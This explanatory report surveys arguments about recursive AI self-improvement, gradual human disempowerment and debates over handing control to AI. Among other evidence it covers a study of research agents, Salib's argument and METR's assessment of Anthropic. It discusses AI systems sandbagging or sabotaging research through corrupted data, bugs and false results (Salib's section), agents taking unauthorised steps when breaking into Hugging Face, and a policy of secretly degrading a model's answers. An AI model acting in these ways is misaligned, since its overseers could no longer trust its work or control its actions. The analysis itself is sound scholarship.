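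AI policy writer Dean Ball describes a related argument, without fully endorsing it, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026). Ten times as much computing power might raise a model's reliability from 90 to 99 percent, but the next tenfold increase would raise it only to 99.9 percent. If a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right, it almost never finishes at 90 percent reliability per step. It finishes 37 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Success on long tasks, which matter most for automating research, can therefore rise by larger amounts even as the gains per step shrink.

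Lambert would be wrong if successive generations of models kept speeding up progress by larger amounts without a matching increase in computing power. METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier fits poorly with linear progress, although one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. His claim that automated research is too narrow is also somewhat weaker now, because the safety improvements that agents found in Anthropic's August 2026 study carried over to larger models. But those agents still had scores to aim for, and Lambert's doubt that AI will discover whole new approaches to building AI remains largely untested.

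Better tests may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If researchers can't measure the gains well, they will struggle to tell whether the losses are growing.

### Routine research before scientific judgement

Ball imagines an AI company with 1,000 research and engineering staff, 800 of whom look for gains within current methods while 200 investigate new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which models can increasingly do. But models rarely come up with interesting hypotheses or research agendas. A brilliant researcher might spend months refining an idea, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power for it.

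The effect of automating the work of the 800 depends on how many gains they have been missing. Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better methods let a company get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. Ball then considers how automated researchers might change that figure. The last column of the table below converts his scenarios into the time needed for a fourfold gain, assuming gains compound evenly through the year.

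| Scenario | Efficiency gain in a year | Time to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| People's present pace | 4 times | 12 months |
| AI adds 20 percent | 4.8 times | 10.6 months |
| AI doubles the yearly gain | 8 times | 8 months |
| AI multiplies the yearly gain by ten | 40 times | 4.5 months |

Ball thinks the tenfold case is unlikely. Even in that case, a year's progress would take four and a half months, which is very fast but not an overnight explosion. But the table leaves out the effect of larger data centres and any improvement in the AI researchers during the year.

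Ball himself expected 2026 to bring faster progress than any earlier year, and he points out that a brilliant researcher with many automated assistants could test ideas that were previously out of reach. His account supports the case for slow progress only if good judgement stays scarce and progress depends on it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested that kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary peer review, which is unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter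 of the accept-or-reject decisions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to those the original authors took, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers spotted many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored length limits and left more than half of the model budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

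Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped run the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology) that their known scepticism about rapid self-improvement could have influenced it. They included collaborators with other views, some of whom disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just become stuck on their early conclusions. Early results from a separate test, InnovationEval, also suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI research (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

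These results support Ball's distinction, but they also show that part of his description is out of date. Early in 2026 he wrote that models were unreliable at running experiments over several days, and by August agents were doing the engineering for six days. They could also propose good directions, so their main weakness was pursuing an idea and recognising when they had answered the question. Anthropic's tests of next steps and *TasteVal* show that other parts of research judgement are improving quickly. The argument would fail if, across many questions with no ready-made score, agents regularly produced work that the original authors would accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models and more papers.

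### The pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the transformation of society to be slower than the improvement in AI capabilities, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Their case doesn't depend on the models being weak. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which leaves room for very large effects.

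Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where faster drug discovery would still leave years of clinical trials. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. The speed at which AI changes medicine is therefore partly a choice. They want institutions to reform so that people get AI's benefits, and society to become more resilient so that it can cope with its harms.

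Kapoor and Narayanan also take automated AI research seriously. They founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to look for early signs of it, and they plan to keep testing agents on open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked automatically and its performance on tasks that can't. They expect quick progress on the first kind, such as making AI systems run more efficiently, but doubt that it will lead to explosive improvement. They add that solving one bottleneck may reveal others.

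The argument about institutions is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but much weaker for AI companies. An AI company can give a new model to its own engineers without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in about fifteen months. Self-improvement inside a company could therefore happen much faster than AI's effects on everyone else. That would also make human direction harder, because the institutions that write and enforce the rules are among those that adapt slowly.

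Evidence against Kapoor and colleagues would have to come from outside the AI industry. For example, they would be wrong if the time needed to test and approve drugs fell sharply with each new generation of models, without any regulatory reform. Figures on code and experiments at AI companies are not evidence of this kind, so the rapid delegation of 2026 has done little to weaken their argument.

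### Whose improvement it is

Salvaggio doubts that there is much of a "self" in self-improvement, because something has to produce the signal that scores a model's work, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. He compares a loop that can't change direction to a microphone in front of its own speaker, where the sound goes round until only noise is left. Agents that run on copies of the same model make this breakdown more likely because they bring too little variety.

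The comparison fits models that score their own answers, but it fits A-Evolve-Training less well because that system found the flaw in its internal score through an external one. A loop needs outside information to avoid this kind of breakdown, but that information doesn't have to come from a person during the run.

In practice, a company chooses the signals, pays for the chips and decides what to release, so it is more accurate to say that the company is using AI to improve its product than that the AI is improving itself. Salvaggio points out that the recent excitement about self-improvement came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also steered the process when it briefly had a policy of secretly making Claude Fable 5 less helpful for some AI research. It expected the policy to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic,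 but Willison objected to a model that would corrupt its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

This matters for responsibility, because a court or regulator can hold a company to account but not a "self". It has little bearing on speed, since a company could run a very fast process for its own purposes. The description would no longer be accurate if an AI system chose its own objectives, obtained its own computing power and carried on after its developer tried to stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 took some steps their developer hadn't authorised, but they weren't building a successor. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson takes a more practical approach, asking how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

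### Why an AI might not want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib offers a different reason to expect limits. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from three premises that people often use to argue that advanced AI threatens humanity:

- A highly capable AI could have almost any goal.
- Whatever its goal, it would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
- Making a more capable system share its creator's goals is very hard.

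Salib argues that if these premises make a more capable AI dangerous to people, they also make it dangerous to the AI that builds it. An AI that understood this would have reason not to improve itself. Salib claims only that capable AI systems may act as if they have fears or desires, not that they literally have them.

Salib points out that an AI can create a rival even by giving its successor a copy of its own goal. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same kind of goal will compete with it for steel. The AI also can't assume that its real goal is the one its developers wrote down. Suppose training rewards a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same reward, might find that casting clips works better and learn to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but it would use the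 metal for something the original doesn't value.

Researchers have seen trained systems pick up the wrong goal. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A model's learned goals are spread across billions of numbers, and Salib argues that an AI would find it about as hard as people do to read those goals and pass them on.

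His prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
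| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can also improve itself | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely first recognize that a more capable AI could be dangerous, then become able to improve itself, and last learn to align a successor. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off for a time at around human ability, if the AI systems get to decide whether to improve themselves.

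That proviso makes the argument less comforting, because developers might keep building better models even if their AI systems would rather they didn't. Salib suggests that the AI systems could respond by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results to stall the research. This would prevent an intelligence explosion only by taking the decision away from people.

If an AI could verify that its successor shared its goals, it would lose its reason to wait. Salib accepts that it might even welcome being replaced, but argues that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve alignment soon too. However, an AI might learn to check a successor against its own goals without helping people check either system against theirs. It might also go ahead without being certain. If its developer will replace it within months anyway, refusing to help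 won't protect its goals, and it may prefer a successor it has helped shape.

An AI that doesn't care about its own survival could still have a reason to refuse to build a successor, if that successor would undo its work. The argument fails for a system that has no lasting goals and simply does the task it receives, including building a better model. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI and that are unaware of their own situation, though he considers them a serious danger.

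Today's leading models don't clearly belong to either group. They can recognise some tests, but it's unclear whether they have lasting goals of their own. Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain the risks of misaligned AI, including to other AI systems, and later models have become much better at AI research. So far, the abilities have appeared in roughly the order he expected, but the reluctance has not appeared. GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training run, and Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly stronger model.

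This weakens Salib's prediction for the models companies use now, but it doesn't refute his argument about a system with lasting goals and the freedom to act on them. If such a system chose to build a more capable successor whose goals it couldn't check, that would be clearer evidence against his argument. The argument would gain support if models that work well on most tasks deliberately did worse when asked to make a successor more capable.

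## The case that people lose direction through ordinary delegation

People could lose their say over where AI development is going, and over much else, even if self-improvement stays slow and no AI system ever turns against anyone. Sam Altman described this possibility at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). He said society might come to depend on AI systems that it can't really understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction", without malice on anyone's part. Altman said people were working to prevent criminal misuse and a rogue AI takeover, but he gave no similar reassurance about this risk.

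*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI will remove this dependence. It predicts that competition will then favour whoever delegates most to AI, until people have too little influence to reverse the process.

### Why institutions serve people

Governments, companies and markets don't automatically act in people's interests. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also influence them because these institutions need their cooperation. A government that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey, and a company that cheats its customers needs staff who will keep quiet. This influence is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever managed without people.

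Dean Ball, who now heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes a similar point about the state in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and taxpayers to fund them, so they have had to bargain with the population. Ball thinks that autonomous systems might soon replace the soldiers, and that the output of data centres might replace wages as a source of revenue.

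Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work, and half the workers go on strike. The state loses 40 percent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI produces most of the wealth and only 20 percent of revenue comes from people's work, the same strike costs the state 10 percent, and the government may decide to wait it out, even though people have the same votes and legal rights as before.

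Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. A state can keep serving people whose taxes it needs less, so the comparison doesn't prove that people would lose out. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norway still needs people as soldiers, officials and workers, and sufficiently capable AI could replace them in those roles too.

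### How the decline could feed itself

A company that has people check every AI decision will usually be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it loses business or relaxes its checks. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it.

In the economy, people whose work is worth less have less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring and investment. In culture, AI writes more of what people read and watch, and becomes a companion to some of them. Until now, ideas have had to spread through people, who had to live with the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could help ideas spread whether or not they benefit people. In the state, automated administration may work well while giving citizens fewer ways to influence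 it.

When people lose influence over one institution, it can become harder for them to use another to correct the problem. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. But by then the government may depend on those companies for revenue, and AI systems may shape what voters read about the proposal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to secure even their own survival, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system planned it.

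The claim that institutions respond to those they depend on is the best supported part of the argument. The forecast that each loss will reinforce the others is much less certain. Several replies since 2025 challenge either that forecast or the idea that AI can replace people so completely.

### The main replies

Ball accepts that AI could end the state's dependence on people but doubts that it will happen as quickly as many in the industry assume. In a Harvard lecture that he published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he attacked what he sees as an unspoken agreement that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if someone who held this view five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would have predicted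 far more joblessness than there is. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and said that autonomous AI companies outcompeting human ones would be a sign that he was.

But employment is a poor measure of influence, because people can keep their jobs while making fewer of the decisions. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that something like this is already happening in AI research.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, institutions will still need people, and people will keep some of the influence that comes from being necessary. How much they keep depends on how many people the institutions need and what for. An agency that keeps twenty officials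 to sign documents is not post-human, but those officials may have little power over it.

The most detailed reply, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), addresses the claim that losses reinforce one another. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause political upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

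There are already signs of opposition. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But Kulveit and colleagues can reply that opposition works through strikes, protests and refused orders, all of which lose force as AI does more of the work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but it isn't very reassuring, since it implies that serious conflict could take the place of a smooth decline.

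*Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) disputes the idea that people lose out when they no longer understand the systems around them. It responds to a column by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, who worried, in Fondacaro's summary, about people handing over their lives "decision by rational decision". Fondacaro points out that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, and thinks the institutions and markets around AI matter more than its intelligence. This argument works better against Klein than against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about institutions. A patient who can't follow everything a surgeon does still has some protection, because the surgeon can lose their licence and the hospital needs patients.

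### One manager, three decisions

The same mechanism can operate inside a single organisation. In a hypothetical AI company, a manager decides which experiments get computing time. Each month the staff write 20 proposals, the manager spends 20 minutes on each, and the best ten go ahead. About four of the ten lead to something useful.

The manager first lets an AI system draft the proposals. The AI drafts 200 a month, and reading them would now take 67 hours instead of under seven. The change looks harmless because writing proposals is tedious and the manager still chooses among them. It would also be easy to reverse, though that would take some staff time.

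So the manager asks the AI to pick the best ten, using criteria the staff have written. The manager checks its choices closely for three months, and six in ten experiments succeed instead of four. Handing over selection is a reasonable response to that evidence, but it also makes refusal harder, because taking selection back would mean giving up a third of the team's successes. Other teams have made the same change, and the company gives more computing time to teams with better results.

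Later the AI reports that the criteria are crude. Experiments that show results within two weeks have usually turned out best, so it suggests giving early results more weight. The data support this, and the manager agrees. Six months later, the team has almost stopped running long studies of how models behave after months of use, though nobody decided that those studies were unimportant. The team's reported success rate has gone up, partly because the team now measures success by the new criteria.

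The manager could overrule the AI at every stage. But once the criteria have changed, the manager has no separate standard for judging the AI's choices wrong, and so has little reason to overrule them. The loss of direction happens mostly at this point, although refusing the AI's choices becomes very difficult at the selection stage.

The law professor Thomas A. Smith writes that institutions often demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). If the experiments fail, the manager has to explain why only if he or she changed the AI's list; otherwise the failure is put down to a bad forecast by the AI. Smith also warns that a system that prepares the record can settle which questions an official gets to consider. This applies even at the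 drafting stage, where the manager was choosing only among ideas the AI had put forward.

Smith mainly argues that deferring to advice that is reliably better than one's own judgment is often rational each time, but the habit can erode the abilities that human control depends on. Telling managers to be braver or more careful won't fix this, because none of their decisions was careless.

### The argument between AI companies in November 2026

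The manager gives up control gradually, without deciding to. Some people think humanity should eventually give up control on purpose, once AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. The leading companies began disputing this publicly in November 2026.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had formed a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not indicate how many employees agree. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined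 AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future", and at a *New York Times* event he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

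Amodei replied on the day the Axios story appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He mainly objected that the story confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wants more such tasks automated, but would slow or stop automation in some circumstances. One is when AI helps develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision, because capabilities might then advance faster than people could control.

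He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with this criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, published by The Next Web. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was somewhat more specific than a slogan. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

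Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that readers can reasonably infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

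Amodei's distinction works well for single decisions. A car that drives itself to an address its passenger chose is not governing anyone. The distinction is less useful for a long series of decisions, as the manager's case shows. Drafting proposals, ranking them and improving the criteria are each tasks, but by the end the AI is largely setting the team's direction. An AI that ran a research group, as Amodei imagined in 2024, would be both doing a job and exercising authority over people.

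### For and against a considered handover

Supporters of handing control to AI often begin with the example of self-driving cars. If human drivers killed 100 people a year in a city and AI drivers would kill 20, keeping human drivers would cause 80 more deaths a year. Mills reports that Amodei and others apply similar reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI does these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical.

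The blogger Scott Alexander goes much further. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would consider simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes this as one of several versions Alexander discusses, and the one he seems to prefer.

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks its opponents lack a workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligence, he thinks every other plan he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. He quotes an OpenAI employee who says that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations keep "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal.

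The best case for a considered handover is that if people will lose control anyway through thousands of sensible small decisions, it would be better to transfer it openly, on terms they choose while they can still bargain. This argument depends on the premise that control can't last, which Ball and Jedlička both give reasons to doubt.

The best argument against this delegation applies even if AI would decide better than people. Teslo asks where most of humanity would get a chance to consent to such an arrangement, and what democracy would mean afterwards. Amodei himself compares the question to old arguments for autocracy, and says that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. The comparison with cars also fails here, because a passenger still chooses the destination and it is easy to check whether fewer people die on the way. People disagree about where society should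 go, so there is no agreed measure of whether an AI has chosen well.

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for Alexander's proposal. If people judged wrongly and the handover were permanent, nobody could correct the mistake. Even if they judged correctly, a permanent handover would bind later generations who might want something else. These objections are strong against a general and permanent transfer of authority, but much weaker against letting AI drive cars or choose drug candidates under rules that people can change.

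### Making a delegation legitimate and revocable

Good results alone don't make a delegation legitimate. Smith separates decisions people make about their own lives from those an official makes about others. Someone who lets an AI plan their finances can weigh how much they value making the decisions themselves. A judge can't make that choice for the people in court, who have a claim to a decision by someone answerable for it. The judge may use an AI's analysis but has to adopt it, and signing it isn't enough to do that.

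One of Ball's principles would extend this beyond the courts. When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, he wants the action to be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. Research managers fall between Smith's two cases. Their choices about computing time are internal company business, but the resulting models affect many people who had no say in them.

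A delegation is revocable only if people can take the work back in practice. Ball warns that people can lose power while they still vote, and that written guarantees don't prevent this. The imaginary manager always had the right to overrule the AI but gradually became unable to use it, because there were too many proposals to read and no independent criteria for judging them. Supervisors may also lose the skill to do the work themselves.

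The manager could keep some of those means by reserving two of the ten monthly experiments for ideas that staff write and choose without the AI. At the success rates in the example, the team would have 0.4 fewer successful experiments a month, but staff would stay in practice and the team could compare the AI's choices with theirs. Staff could also keep control of the criteria and explain in writing why they accept the AI's recommendations as well as why they reject them.

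For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may decide in some areas, taxing the wealth it produces and strengthening the ways people take part in decisions. Most of these measures need a government that still responds to its citizens, so they would be easier to adopt before people lose much influence.

Smith expects the benefits of preserving human judgement to become harder to measure as machine judgement improves. In the example, if the AI's success rate rose from six in ten to eight in ten, the two reserved experiments would mean 0.8 fewer successes a month, twice the previous loss. The manager would then have to justify a growing loss by the risk of a mistake the AI hadn't yet made.

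## Does AI-led research speed itself up?

AI can speed up research without causing it to keep accelerating. If AI systems double a company's rate of progress and the rate then holds steady, the company reaches each milestone in half the time. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. There is now fairly good evidence that AI has made research at Anthropic faster, but much less evidence on whether this speed-up can lead to further ones.

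### A model of research that feeds itself

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model of how research produces new technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapted it to AI. Their main variable is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. A company that finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power has doubled *A*. In its simplest form, the model is:

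d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The symbol ^ means "to the power of". The other symbols have these meanings:

- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which efficiency improves.
- *R* is research effort, which combines people's work, AI systems' work and the computing power for experiments.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from extra effort. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
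- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If it is 0, the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gain.

If λ and β are both 1, a company that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research, is about 1. They base this on estimates that algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power have each roughly tripled every year.

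Companies have so far supplied the extra effort mostly by hiring people and buying chips. Better AI models could supply it instead if:

(λ/β) × ε(*R*,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) > 1

Here *C* is the capability of the company's models. Each ε (epsilon) is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 percent. So ε(*C*,*A*) measures how much the models improve when algorithms get better, and ε(*R*,*C*) measures how much research effort increases when the models get better.

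If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when the company adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, progress is exponential. Below 1, it slows down unless the company keeps adding people and chips. The elasticities can change, so acceleration may start and later stop.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. That gain would have to roughly double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so each point would have to raise effort by about 15 percent.

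The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated in the March 2026 survey, the gain is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50 percent, so each round of the feedback loop is weaker than the last.

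Even 9 percent probably overstates the average, because the staff estimate is likely too high and people's work is only part of research effort. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They called the effect of better AI models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

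### How scarce computing power changes the result

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the speedup from AI labour depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. The table shows an invented example of a company where research labour and computing power for experiments start out equally important. The company then gets 10 or 100 times as much research labour from AI, but no more computing power.

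| How well labour can replace computing power | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Well (elasticity of substitution 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

In the bottom row, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs. As effort nears that limit, ε(*R*,*C*) falls towards zero and the acceleration stops.

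*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power and got opposite answers from two models. Labour replaces computing power well in the baseline model but poorly in the other, which assumes that the important experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest AI models. The difference matters because a fixed stock of chips can run fewer full-scale experiments as AI models grow.

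Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by the smaller of that computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling efficiency alone leaves it at 100, but doubling both raises it to 400.

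Acceleration can also stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45 percent, but further work on that process can save only another 5 percent of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", probably starting with work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently.

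Computing power can grow too, because more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. That loop is slower than one made only of software, and it depends on people allowing data centres to be built. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Having enough chips may not be sufficient either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that research inputs will grow faster than anyone learns to coordinate so many AI researchers working at once.

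### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual pace comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

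The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, mostly by changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

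The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Most of the METR team still concluded that progress had roughly doubled, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

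A single unusually good model could also make a trend look steeper. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. METR could see models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make a one-off jump less likely. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later rise.

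METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80 percent of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.6. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

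Outsiders can't check that attribution, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR couldn't describe. Algorithmic progress is the *A* in the growth model, so the redactions removed some of the data that economists most need. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

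The redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the argument. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

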